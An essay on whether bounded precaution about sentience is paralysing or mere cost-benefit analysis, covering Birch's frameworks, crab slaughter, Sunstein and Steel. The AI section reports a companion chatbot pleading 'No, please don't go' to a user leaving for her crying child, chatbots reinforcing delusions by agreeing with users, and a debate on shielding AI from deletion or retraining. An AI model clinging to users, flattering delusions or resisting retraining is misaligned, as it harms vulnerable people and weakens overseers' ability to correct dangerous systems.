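# Is Limited Precaution About Sentience Either Paralysing or Just Cost-Benefit Analysis?

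## What precaution about sentience requires, and the dilemma raised against it

A precautionary principle about sentience is a rule for how to treat a being when nobody knows whether it can suffer. Most of the discussion concerns animals, but the same problem arises with unresponsive patients, human fetuses, laboratory-grown brain tissue and AI systems. Crab slaughter is a typical case. Cooks and food processors often boil crabs alive, though they could stun them first with some extra equipment and time. Boiling crabs alive hurts them badly if they feel pain, but if they feel nothing, the money spent on stunning is wasted. A government considering whether to make stunning compulsory has to decide without knowing whether crabs feel pain.

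The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. In *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Birch points to experiments in which Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs behaved as though they were weighing the quality of the shell against the strength of the shock, which a simple reflex would not explain. Experiments from the late 1980s and early 1990s seemed to show that morphine relieved pain in crabs, but Stuart Barr and Elwood found no such effect in shore crabs in 2011, and suggested that the drug had only made the earlier animals temporarily unable to move.

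Lawmakers have responded differently to evidence of this kind. The European Union left decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and crayfish, out of its 2010 directive on laboratory animals after biomedical researchers opposed a draft that covered them. In Britain, a government-commissioned review led by Birch persuaded the government to extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all decapods, and to octopuses and their relatives, according to his university, the London School of Economics (LSE). Including crabs in welfare law does not settle what the law should require of the people who kill them.

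### Sentience, precaution and expected value

Sentience, in this debate, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Some philosophers use the word more broadly, for any subjective experience. An animal could be sentient in only this broader sense. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested, for example, that insects might experience their surroundings and their own movements without finding any of it pleasant or unpleasant. Birch uses the narrow sense because he thinks good and bad feelings are what matter when legislators consider whether to protect an animal.

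Weak precaution is the view that lack of certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted by a United Nations conference on environment and development in 1992. Under this principle, states may not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong precaution is the view that people should stop an activity whenever it might cause serious harm, regardless of what they lose by stopping. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger than the Rio principle but weaker than strong precaution. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, the statement emphasises the demand for action and places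 the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

For crabs, weak precaution only stops a minister from citing doubt about their pain as a sufficient excuse for doing nothing. She could still decline to require stunning for other reasons, such as its price. Strong precaution would require her to ban live boiling merely because it might hurt, whatever the ban cost. The views that matter most in the debate about sentience lie between these two. They amount to bounded precaution, a precautionary principle limited by an evidence requirement and a proportionality requirement. The evidence requirement sets the minimum evidence of sentience needed before anyone has to consider an animal's possible suffering. The proportionality requirement is that a precaution must fit the risk, doing neither too little nor too much.

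Critics compare this with a more familiar way of handling uncertainty, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example with invented numbers, stunning a crab costs C = 1 unit, boiling a sentient crab alive does H = 20 units of harm, and p is the probability that crabs are sentient. If stunning prevents all of that harm, it has the higher expected value whenever p × H is greater than C, which here means whenever p is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. At p = 10 per cent, boiling a crab unstunned carries an expected harm of 2 units and saves 1. At p = 3 per cent, the expected harm is only 0.6 units, so not stunning has the higher expected value.

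Cost-benefit analysis applies this arithmetic to policy. The analyst puts every expected cost and benefit on one scale and picks the option whose benefits most exceed its costs. Cost-effectiveness analysis is narrower, because the analyst takes the goal as fixed and looks only for the cheapest way to reach it. For example, an official could use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether stunning crabs before slaughter is worth the price of the equipment, then use cost-effectiveness analysis to choose a stunning method.

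### Birch's principle of 2017 and framework of 2024

Birch adapted his 2017 Animal Sentience Precautionary Principle from the Rio wording, replacing the environment with animal welfare. The principle holds that where there are "threats of serious, negative animal welfare outcomes", a "lack of full scientific ..." about whether the animals are sentient "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against those outcomes.

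The substitution also changes the kind of uncertainty. Environmental regulators are typically unsure whether a chemical or gas causes some damage. Everybody agrees about what boiling water does to a crab's body, but it is uncertain whether the crab feels anything. Birch expects that scientists will never entirely remove this doubt, for crabs or any other animal, so regulators who had to wait for certainty would never act.

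On its own, the principle is weak precaution. Birch makes it more specific by following the philosopher Stephen John, who reads precautionary principles as pairs of rules, one about evidence and one about action. For evidence, Birch proposes that legislators treat a whole order of animals as sentient once properly conducted experiments have found at least one credible indicator of sentience, to the usual standard of statistical significance, in at least one of its species. He thinks the hermit crab experiments meet this standard for all of the roughly 15,000 species of decapod. For action, he proposes that legislators aim to extend animal protection law to every order that meets the standard.

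The rule about action contains the most disputed step. Birch holds that once the evidence meets the required standard, policy-makers should not weigh the goal of preventing the suffering against their other goals, but should go straight to asking how to prevent it most cost-effectively. A minister who follows this rule would look for the least costly way to spare crabs without first asking whether sparing them is worth the price. Birch argues that science and legislation already move slowly, and that a further round of weighing would let serious harm continue in the meantime. The rule applies only to grave harms, but he argues that numbers can make a harm grave, citing the one to three trillion wild fish that fisheries catch each year. He also concedes that anyone who thinks it is never right to act without weighing expected costs against expected benefits will reject the principle.

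Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, offers a more elaborate framework that covers humans and AI systems as well as other animals. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that "it would be irresponsible to ignore" in decisions affecting the system, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A system is an "investigation priority" if the evidence falls short of this standard but further research could plausibly change that, and human activity affects the system in ways that might call for precautions. Birch classes adult crabs, lobsters, octopuses and insects as sentience candidates, and spiders and insect larvae as investigation priorities, based on his reading of the science. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends that decision-makers stop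 asking whether a system is sentient and ask which of these categories, if either, it falls into.

Three principles then connect the evidence to policy. The first is that people ought at least to avoid causing sentient beings gratuitous suffering, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. The second is that it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate to those risks. The third is that judgements of proportionality should be guided by informed, democratic and inclusive processes, such as a citizens' panel applying four tests that Birch abbreviates as PARC. He thinks there is a case that a ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning would be proportionate, but he offers this as a proposal for such a panel to debate.

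So clearing the bar has different consequences in the two versions. In 2017 it led to legal protection, and the question of whether the protection was worth its cost was deliberately excluded. In 2024 it leads to a debate about proportionality, in which people can hardly avoid bringing up costs. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay on Birch's book and two others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) observe that the second principle literally requires decision-makers only to consider the question of precautions. They choose to read it as also requiring decision-makers to act on whatever they responsibly conclude. The change leaves Birch open to two objections. The 2017 version looks as if it could forbid too much, because legislators must act without weighing costs, while the 2024 version could be ordinary cost-benefit weighing, since it requires them to judge what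 is proportionate.

### The dilemma and the replies to it

The two criticisms combine into a single argument against bounded precaution:

1. Either a bounded precautionary principle can forbid the option with the highest expected value, or it cannot.
2. If it can, that is because a credible risk of serious harm is enough to put an option off limits.
3. In most choices that matter, every option carries a credible risk of serious harm, including the option of taking precautions.
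4. So if the principle can forbid the option with the highest expected value, it will often forbid every option, its own precautions included. (From 2 and 3.)
5. If the principle cannot forbid the option with the highest expected value, it is just cost-benefit analysis.
6. So bounded precaution is either paralysing or just cost-benefit analysis. (From 1, 4 and 5.)

The paralysis objection is that the principle forbids everything, and the reduction objection is that it adds nothing to expected-value weighing. Premise 1 covers all the possibilities, so it can't be denied, and 4 and 6 follow from the other lines. Anyone replying to the argument therefore has to dispute 2, 3 or 5.

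Some replies deny premise 2, the claim that any credible risk of serious harm counts against an option in the same way. In *Refining the precautionary framework*, his reply to commentators on the original article, Birch (2017) holds that there are several precautionary principles, each for a particular kind of risk, rather than one for all decisions. The principle for animal sentience does not cover risks to medical progress, for example. Formal decision rules that rank grave risks above lesser ones also conflict with premise 2. Because such a rule does not treat all serious risks alike, it can override expected value and still permit at least one option.

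Those who rely on an evidence bar dispute Premise 3. They argue that most of the harms critics attribute to precautions are too speculative to clear the bar, so the precautions remain permissible. Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, defend a bar of this general type for invertebrates, with four neurobiological and four behavioural criteria. How much an evidence bar helps depends on the case, since the harms of some precautions are well documented.

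The remaining replies reject premise 5. They grant that precaution may never forbid the option with the highest expected value, but deny that this makes it cost-benefit analysis. One version treats precaution as a meta-norm, a rule about how decisions may be made rather than which option to choose. A meta-norm does not forbid practices such as live boiling, but it can forbid a ministry from using a decision method that stalls whenever probabilities are missing, as cost-benefit analysis may. Other versions hold that judging proportionality differs from judging whether benefits exceed costs, or that the decision belongs to a representative group of citizens, whatever an analyst calculates. One can also accept premise 5 and deny that it is an objection.

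### Where the dilemma comes from

Critics of precaution in environmental policy make a similar argument, which the philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). These critics, among them the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, say that a strong precautionary principle is incoherent because regulations carry their own risks, so the principle would forbid the steps it recommends. A weak principle, they say, is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. A review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the choice as one between a vacuous principle and a self-refuting one.

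Steel also argues that some quick answers to the charge of incoherence fail. A fixed evidence threshold does not remove the incoherence, because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may reach the same threshold, and the principle will then recommend both for and against the precaution. Pointing out that precautions can be milder than outright bans is not enough either, since a mild precaution can also have serious side effects. Steel thinks proportionality is the right answer, but only once it is defined. His own definition requires that a precaution not be ruled out by the same version of the principle that justified it, and that decision-makers prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Birch says he intended his 2017 rules to be proportionate in this sense.

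The charge of incoherence applies to sentience more or less unchanged, but the other half of the dilemma is different. Steel's critics say that weak precaution is trivial, meaning that everyone already accepts it, whereas critics of bounded precaution about sentience say that it reduces to cost-benefit analysis. A principle can reduce to cost-benefit analysis without being trivial, since many people reject cost-benefit analysis and many governments fail to carry it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists vacuity and redundancy as separate objections.

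The objection that weak precaution is trivial should be kept separate from the objection that it reduces to cost-benefit analysis, because the standard reply to the first does not answer the second. Defenders of weak precaution reply that governments have repeatedly treated missing proof as a reason to wait, as they did while evidence linking asbestos to lung disease built up, so the principle requires something that people were not already doing. This is a good reply to the charge that the principle is empty, but the principle could still be redundant. An official who multiplied even a modest probability of lung disease by the number of people exposed might well have acted early too.

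No single critic appears to have put the whole dilemma to Birch. Its parts come from different people, who are mostly friendly to him. The paralysis side comes from the philosopher Colin Klein (2017), who in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments* imagines research on decapods that might help to cure cancer. Klein still calls Birch's extension of the principle to animals plausible and, following Steel, regards precaution as a meta-norm. The reduction side comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2017), who in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* largely supports precaution about animals and thinks that maximising expected welfare is the best reason for it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong come nearest to raising both sides. They ask whether Birch's reasoning differs from expected-value reasoning at all, and they point out that caution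 about human liberty or livelihoods can conflict with caution about fish, but they do not combine these points into a dilemma.

In a recent commentary on Birch's book, Farhan Lakhany (2026) describes a different "precautionary dilemma". In his version, Birch can either stay neutral among theories of consciousness, in which case every living thing becomes a sentience candidate, or give useful guidance by taking a side. That dilemma is about which systems count as sentience candidates, whereas the one about paralysis and cost-benefit analysis arises even if everyone agrees on the candidates.

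### Three things "reduces to" can mean

Premise 5 is ambiguous in a way that matters to the argument. Saying that precaution reduces to cost-benefit analysis could mean that the two lead to the same verdicts, that they have the same justification, or that they involve the same procedure.

Precaution and expected-value maximisation give the same verdicts only if they would choose the same option in every case, so one clear divergence is enough to show that they differ. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong hold that precaution is distinctive only if it sometimes tells people to avoid the worst outcomes even when doing so lowers expected value. With the invented numbers above, that could mean requiring cooks to stun crabs even at a 3 per cent chance of sentience, when the expected harm is smaller than the cost of stunning. They find it unclear whether Birch wants this. His case for caution often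 rests on the claim that under-attribution, treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing, tends to do worse harm than over-attribution, treating a non-sentient thing as if it could feel. An expected-value maximiser can accept that claim and include it in the calculation.

Sameness of justification is the weaker claim that the best reason to adopt the precautionary principle is that doing so maximises expected welfare. Ng makes this claim, and Birch has some sympathy with it, though he adds that one could equally derive the principle from a duty to protect animals from unnecessary suffering. Even if Ng is right about the justification, the principle and cost-benefit analysis may give different verdicts. A speed limit, for example, may be meant to reduce expected harm, yet it forbids a careful driver from speeding on an empty road, where the expected harm is close to nothing. A legislator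 might similarly adopt an evidence bar because following it does more good over the years than case-by-case judgement would, while knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong answer by the standard of expected value.

Sameness of procedure concerns what officials do. A cost-benefit analyst has to find a common unit for a crab's suffering, a fishmonger's income and a researcher's paperwork, and then add everything up. Birch doubts that anyone can do this without endless argument. He thinks that protecting decapods is worth the cost to food producers and scientists, but calls this a qualitative judgement rather than the result of a calculation. The 2017 principle is meant as a "shortcut" past the dispute about units. It sets a bar in advance and calls for action when the evidence meets it. This procedure would differ from cost-benefit analysis even if the two methods always reached the same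 verdicts. The 2024 framework is harder to classify, since a citizens' panel debating proportionality may well list costs and benefits much as an economist would. But the panel could still give severe suffering more weight than its expected value, so a shared procedure would not guarantee shared verdicts either.

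## How a principle that forbids options can end up forbidding all of them

The best-known version of the paralysis objection is in Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), which targets the strong precautionary principle as applied to health, safety and the environment. To avoid making the principle absurd, he reads it as requiring that a risk have some scientific plausibility, so an unsupported worry is not enough to trigger it. But the bar is very low, and any risk that clears it creates a presumption in favour of strict controls.

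Sunstein objects that this principle gives no guidance at all. Because controls have plausible risks too, the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates", as he writes in *Precautions & nature*. Suppose a government is deciding how long companies must test new drugs before selling them. An inadequately tested drug might kill people, so the principle forbids brief testing. Lengthy testing keeps useful drugs from patients who might die without them, so the principle forbids that as well. A compromise carries some of each risk, so the principle forbids it for both reasons.

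Precautions can also do harm by replacing one hazard with another. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and the substitutes for asbestos have their own risks. Even a precaution without these side effects costs money, and Sunstein cites evidence that expensive regulation causes deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. The estimates he cites range from one death per $7 million spent to one per $50 million, though he says both the effect and its cause are disputed.

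His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how the principle applies to such numbers. In the worst case, keeping the old limit of 50 parts per billion would have caused more than 100 deaths a year. Lowering the limit to 10 parts would have cost over $200 million a year, which on the most pessimistic estimate would have led to about 30 deaths. Someone comparing these worst cases would lower the limit, but someone who thought the new limit might save as few as six lives a year, which was also possible, might keep the old one. The strong principle uses neither comparison. It forbids both limits, the old one because of the 100 deaths and the new one because of the 30.

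### Which step does the work

Sunstein's argument has four steps:

1. The principle forbids any option that carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
2. Carrying on with the activity carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
3. Every precaution against that risk, including a partial one, also carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
4. So the principle forbids every option.

Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims, and in many policy disputes they are true. The philosopher Martin Peterson's theorem about precautionary decision rules, by contrast, is purely formal. The argument depends mostly on step 1, which lets any plausible serious harm rule out an option, however likely or bad the harms of the alternatives. A principle that forbade only the riskier of two options would leave the other one open. A principle that counted only certain kinds of harm would also leave an option open, as long as one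 of the two was free of those harms.

It would also help to count only the harm that people cause, not the harm they fail to prevent. A regulator who delays a drug does not make anyone ill, so the deaths of untreated patients would no longer count against the delay. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that Birch's 2024 principles allow this distinction, since they are worded in terms of causing suffering and creating risks. But replacement hazards would still count, because if a ban on nuclear power leads a country to burn more coal, somebody causes the extra pollution.

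In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) borrows a classification from the legal scholar Richard Stewart that shows how few precautionary principles include step 1. Under one of Stewart's four versions, uncertainty simply should not prevent regulation. Another calls for a margin of safety, and a third requires the best available technology. Only the fourth prohibits an activity unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. Sunstein does not attack the weak versions, so his argument counts against bounded precaution about sentience only to the extent that such precaution works like the prohibitory version.

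### Crabs, cancer patients and newborn babies

The argument applies easily to crabs. Boiling them alive might cause severe pain, so the strong principle forbids it. But if food companies had to spend $7 million on stunning equipment, Sunstein's most pessimistic figure implies that one person would die as a result, so the principle forbids compulsory stunning too. Few people would consider that predicted death a serious reason to keep boiling crabs alive, but the strong principle gives no grounds for ignoring it.

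Klein gives an example with higher human stakes. Decapods might be sentient, so the principle implies that scientists should not experiment on them. But experiments on decapods might help to cure cancer and prevent a great deal of human suffering, so the principle also implies that scientists should go ahead. Klein stresses that the principle requires only a "weak could". Evidence that a cure is likely isn't needed, because the principle doesn't require evidence that crabs are likely to be sentient either. Although the example is invented, Birch notes that when governments consider extending animal welfare law, bioscience industry representatives worry about the medical breakthroughs that might be lost if research becomes more difficult.

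Until the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, according to a blog post about Birch's book (Oxford University Press, 2024). They doubted that newborns could feel pain, and they worried about the risks of the drugs. A strong precautionary principle would have forbidden them to operate without anaesthetic, because the babies might suffer, and also to operate with it, because the drugs might do harm. Leaving a sick baby untreated would often have been dangerous too. Researchers then found that surgery without anaesthetic caused massive stress responses, which did lasting damage to the babies' development, and that using anaesthetic was far safer. This evidence, together with a public outcry, changed medical practice. A strong principle would still have forbidden both kinds of surgery, even once it was clear which risk was greater.

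Sunstein says that many people think the strong principle gives guidance only because they look at part of the situation. Someone picturing a crab in boiling water and someone picturing a cancer patient each find it obvious what caution requires, but they reach opposite conclusions. People also mind losses more than they value equivalent gains, so they notice a new danger more than a benefit that never arrives. A ban on research therefore feels cautious even if it leads to more deaths than it prevents.

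### Caution about suffering and caution about liberty

In Sunstein's examples, a single principle about serious harm counts against both options. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a different conflict, between people who are cautious about different things. Suppose there is suggestive evidence that fish feel pain when caught. People who most want to avoid hurting fish will restrict fishing until there is evidence that it is harmless, while those who most want to avoid harming the people who catch, sell and eat fish, or interfering with their freedom, will allow fishing until the evidence of pain is stronger.

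Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong trace the second kind of caution to John Stuart Mill. Mill held that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, but he saw that this allows too much restriction if speculative harms count. Catholics could then ban Protestant worship by claiming that it harms them. They read Mill as in effect adopting a precautionary principle, on which nobody may restrict liberty without enough reason to believe that a sentient creature would otherwise come to harm. This principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an activity, whereas Birch's puts it on those who want to risk harming a creature that might be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason always to prefer one to the other.

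This conflict need not cause paralysis. A government that followed only Birch's principle, or only Mill's, would know what to do about fishing. But a government advised to "err on the side of caution" would not know which of the two to follow. It would be paralysed only if it adopted both and refused to compromise on either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Birch would compromise on his own, since a severe restriction of liberty might fail his test of proportionality. If so, a government could use his principle only after somebody had judged how much restriction of liberty a fish's possible pain justifies.

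### Steel's consistency requirement

Steel treats the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks, for the kind of harm, the amount of evidence and the precaution to take. Filling them in produces one version of the principle. His definition of proportionality includes a consistency requirement that is meant to prevent paralysis, under which no version may recommend a precaution that the same version also recommends against.

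A suitable version of the precautionary principle can easily support compulsory stunning without also forbidding it. Suppose it requires governments to mandate stunning if good experiments indicate that a practice causes animals severe pain. The same version would rule out stunning only if good experiments indicated that stunning itself causes animals severe pain. The cost to fishmongers wouldn't count against stunning, because this version considers only severe pain in animals.

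Klein has in mind a version of the precautionary principle that covers any chance of serious suffering, in humans or other animals. It recommends a ban on research using decapods, such as crabs, because the animals might suffer, but it also recommends against the ban, because the ban might delay a cure for cancer. It rejects milder precautions for the same reason. An ethical review of each experiment, for example, takes time and so might also delay a cure. If a bare possibility of harm is enough to rule out a precaution, almost every precaution will be ruled out. The principle will then end up recommending nothing, and the experiments will continue with no protection for the crabs.

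Steel's requirement therefore removes the contradiction by denying premise 2 of the dilemma, because a credible risk no longer rules out an option unless some precaution passes the test. But the requirement does not guarantee that any precaution will pass. If somebody fills in the blanks badly, the principle will permit everything, whereas a strong principle would have forbidden everything. A useful version has to demand better evidence than Klein's does or cover fewer kinds of harm.

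### A separate principle for each kind of risk

Birch answers Klein partly by tailoring a separate principle to each kind of harm. His principle covers only animal welfare, so it cannot require anyone to do research on decapods in the hope of curing cancer. The two instructions in Klein's example therefore cannot both follow from it.

He adds that his principle would not ban the research anyway. It would bring decapods under animal welfare law, which regulates experiments without prohibiting them. This makes Klein's example less alarming, but the mild effect of the principle in this case does not by itself answer the general objection.

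Birch admits that his answer would face a problem if there were a credible risk that extending animal welfare law would cause an environmental or public health catastrophe. The principle for animal sentience would then conflict with the precautionary principles for the environment or public health. He thinks there is no such risk.

Birch is probably right about crabs. Governments already regulate experiments on mice and other vertebrates, and medical research continues. But he lists extra paperwork, "leading to less research being done", among the law's possible drawbacks. Whether this amounts to a clash depends on how much lost research counts as a catastrophe and how strong the evidence has to be. Fruit flies are a harder case because so many laboratories use them. Birch acknowledges that protecting insects would bring a very large amount of research under regulation for the first time.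 If the evidence supports protecting them, his response is "So be it", but he also asks for streamlined approval procedures and careful attention to cost-effectiveness.

Tailoring stops a principle from contradicting itself, but two tailored principles can still conflict. In one of Sunstein's examples, naval exercises may harm whales and other marine mammals, but suspending them may leave a country less prepared for war. A principle about animal welfare would count against the exercises, and a principle about national security would count against suspending them. To decide, a government would need a way to rank the two principles or compare the risks, and Birch's reply to Klein provides neither.

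Tailoring also doesn't help when animals are at risk whether or not a government acts. Stricter fishing rules might harm far more animals than they protected if they led people to eat farmed insects instead of fish. The animal welfare principle would cover both effects. The government would then have to rely on Steel's consistency requirement, which would rule out the stricter rules if the evidence about insects were good enough.

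A critic like Sunstein could object that tailored principles build in the narrowness he complains about. A principle that covers only animal welfare gives clear instructions because it leaves out everything else. One defence is that officials neglect animals, so they need a rule that directs their attention to animal welfare. Sunstein considers a similar defence of environmental precaution and finds it plausible in some settings, but he notes that environmental values are sometimes on both sides of a question and that the interests on the other side may be neglected too. Neither reservation matters much for crab slaughter, because stunning threatens few other animals and the food industry can defend its own interests. The second reservation is more serious for medical research, where future patients stand to lose and may not know it.

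By 2024 Birch had moved away from general principles of this kind. In *The Edge of Sentience*, he lists Sunstein among the critics who dissuaded him from arguing for precautions "in a top-down fashion". He instead proposes judging what would be proportionate in each case, so a clash between principles becomes a disagreement about what to do in that case. Such a disagreement is easier to settle if one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other.

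### Is it worse to overlook sentience than to imagine it?

Birch thinks that under-attributing sentience tends to do sentient beings "terrible harms". Over-attributing it can also do harm, by wasting time and money and distracting people from other cases, but he thinks these harms are "often much less serious and of a different, more controllable kind". If under-attribution is usually worse, there is a reason to lean towards precaution when both have risks.

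Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong question the word "often". Over-attribution could often be less serious than under-attribution, and in other cases often be more serious. Birch's argument needs the stronger claim that it tends to be less serious. Establishing that requires knowing how frequent and how severe each mistake is, which depends partly on which creatures are sentient, and nobody knows that. They give the example of a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. Even if all insects are sentient, it does not follow that destroying the colony is worse. They find it unclear whether caution favours the ants or the neighbour.

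Birch's claim has some historical support. He argues that decision-makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were too sure that sentience was absent, as the surgeons who operated on newborns were. But this record may be one-sided, because wrongly denying sentience is easier to discover than wrongly attributing it. An unresponsive patient who was conscious all along may recover and say so, but a being that was never sentient could not report that it had been given pain relief it did not need.

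Comparing the severity of the two mistakes is also not enough, because their probabilities matter. A precaution has the higher expected value only if the harm it would prevent is more than 1/p times its cost, where p is again the probability of sentience. If there is a 10 per cent chance that crabs are sentient, the suffering that stunning would prevent if they are must be more than ten times as bad as the cost of stunning. That is easy to believe when the animal would otherwise be boiled alive, but it would be much harder to believe if the precaution were an end to all fishing.

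Birch remarks that the harms of over-attribution are more controllable, which is a further reason to lean towards precaution. A government that requires crabs to be stunned can repeal the rule if scientists discover that crabs feel nothing, and it loses only the money already spent. But if crabs turn out to feel pain, nobody can undo the suffering of those already boiled. This argument is weaker for precautions that hold up medical research, since the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment can't be undone either.

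For cheap precautions against severe suffering, such as stunning crabs, the claim that under-attributing sentience is worse than over-attributing it looks sound. It answers the charge of paralysis, but it does so by comparing the two risks. Sunstein foresaw this move in the debate about global warming, where defenders of precaution can say that warming is a far greater danger than the cost of preventing it. He welcomed the argument because it leads towards weighing all the risks against each other, which he wanted governments to do instead of following the precautionary principle.

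### Possible sentience in AI systems

In 2017 Birch declined to extend his principle to AI, calling that a different debate for another occasion. His 2024 framework does cover AI systems, but the claim that under-attribution is worse is much more controversial for them. Kaczmarek (2026) challenges it in *The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle*. She writes about moral status (deserving consideration for one's own sake), and sentience is one of her main examples of what might confer it. She accepts that under-attribution could do graver harm in the end, especially since so many people use chatbots at once, but argues that over-attribution is much more likely to do harm and is already doing it.

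Kaczmarek's evidence includes reports of psychiatric patients with delusions about a special relationship with a chatbot. According to one media report, a man tried to kill someone because he believed that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being he had met in its software. She also worries about misdirected care, and cites a conversation in which a woman told the companion chatbot Replika that she had to stop because her child was crying, and it replied, "No, please don't go."

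These examples show that believing in a chatbot's feelings can be dangerous, but they are weaker evidence against precautionary policy. A man who is certain that a company murdered his companion is not applying a rule for cases of doubt. Kaczmarek observes that people can develop delusions about almost anything, and that chatbots may reinforce these delusions by agreeing with users and keeping up long, emotional role-play. Companies could change that behaviour whatever the law said about sentience. Official precautions might still encourage such beliefs, but her examples do not show that they would.

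Her concern about AI safety is more directly relevant to policy. Developers delete and retrain AI systems that behave dangerously. The philosopher Robert Long has pointed out that this might be grossly immoral if the systems had moral status. Rules that protected AI systems from deletion and retraining could therefore leave people less safe. Long and Jeff Sebo think the conflict may be only apparent, because AI systems could learn oppressive behaviour from people who practise it, so treating the systems better might make them safer. This may be true of some measures, but a developer with a dangerous system would still have to decide whether to delete it.

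The probability of sentience also matters. Kaczmarek considers pain far more likely in animals than in current AI systems, which have no pain receptors and nothing like the hormones involved in animal emotion. When a language model describes its own suffering, it may only be reproducing patterns from its training text. She reports several estimates, though they measure different things. Sebo and Long suggest a one in a thousand chance that AI systems with moral standing will exist by 2030. AI researchers in a survey gave a 1 per cent chance that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25 per cent chance that they will exist by 2034. If those were probabilities of sentience, a precaution would have to prevent harm more than 1,000, 100 and 4 times as great, respectively, as the loss it causes. Someone who judges the relative badness of the two mistakes the same way in both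 years could therefore support a precaution in 2034 that they did not support in 2024.

So a general claim that under-attribution is worse doesn't support precautions for crabs and chatbots equally. In a commentary on Birch's book, the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a more domain-sensitive justification of the priority Birch gives to avoiding under-attribution. He also wants Birch to distinguish between forms of risk aversion, since they may lead to different policies. In an earlier article about laboratory-made substitutes for human brains, Żuradzki had argued that regulators should consider the consequences of both over-attribution and under-attribution. For crabs, a domain-sensitive justification might give reasons to think that they may be sentient, that boiling would hurt them badly if they are, and that stunning them is only a small burden. Someone defending legal rights for chatbots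 would have to make a separate case on each point.

Schwitzgebel has argued that people could make a grave mistake either by denying human-like rights to machines whose moral status is uncertain or by granting those rights. He calls this the Full Rights Dilemma. Denying rights may greatly wrong the machines, while granting rights may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests. He and Mara Garza recommend avoiding the choice by not creating such machines. Kaczmarek replies that a moratorium may do harm too, and that a cautious government should take this into account. She would not combine a neural network with a living organism that could feel pain, at least if sentience were plausible and the benefits unclear. But she thinks halting the development of language models merely because nobody can rule out self-awareness could be disproportionate.

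A strong precautionary principle that covered both mistakes would bring back complete paralysis. It would forbid granting the machines rights, forbid refusing them rights, and forbid a moratorium if the benefits lost were serious enough. Birch's framework avoids this because it requires people to consider proportionate precautions and does not forbid every option that carries a risk. His proposals for AI are also fairly modest. He suggests licensing companies whose work might create a sentience candidate, with a code of practice that includes transparency. But he adds that regulation should run ahead of the risks posed by current technology, which means accepting some harm from over-attribution now in case later systems are sentient.

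Some precautions do little harm whichever mistake people are making. For example, letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation does almost no harm if the chatbot feels nothing. Kaczmarek argues that people have reasons to avoid cruelty to lifelike machines anyway, because of what such cruelty reveals about their character. A government worried about both mistakes can adopt measures like these without deciding which mistake is worse. But it will have to decide when the stakes are high on both sides, as with legal rights or a ban on deleting dangerous systems. Neither bounded precaution nor a general preference for caution determines which way it should lean on those questions.

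## Whether an evidence requirement prevents paralysis

The paralysis objection depends on every option carrying a credible risk of serious harm. An evidence requirement excludes merely speculative risks. Shock experiments on hermit crabs provide evidence that live boiling may cause harm. If the most serious objection to compulsory stunning is that it might somehow lead to disaster, a government that applies the requirement can disregard that risk and mandate stunning.

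### Catastrophes that anyone can invent

The philosopher Neil Manson showed that a precautionary principle with no evidence requirement can forbid the precautions it calls for. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he described a "catastrophe principle", which calls for precautions whenever nobody can rule out that an activity will be catastrophic. Pascal's wager has the same form. It recommends believing in the Christian God because God might punish unbelief with eternal suffering. The usual reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of fear and rewards those who follow the evidence, so the bare possibility of hell counts against belief as well as for it. Manson similarly objected that somebody can always imagine a way for a precaution to end in catastrophe, so the catastrophe principle will forbid the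 precaution too.

It is just as easy to invent catastrophes about sentience. Suppose somebody claims, without evidence, that stunning leaves crabs unable to move but in worse pain than boiling would cause. If so, compulsory stunning would be a disaster for crabs. A principle tailored to animal welfare cannot exclude this claim, because it is about animal welfare, but an evidence requirement excludes it until somebody tests it. The claim would be worth testing, because Barr and Elwood suspected that morphine merely immobilised crabs.

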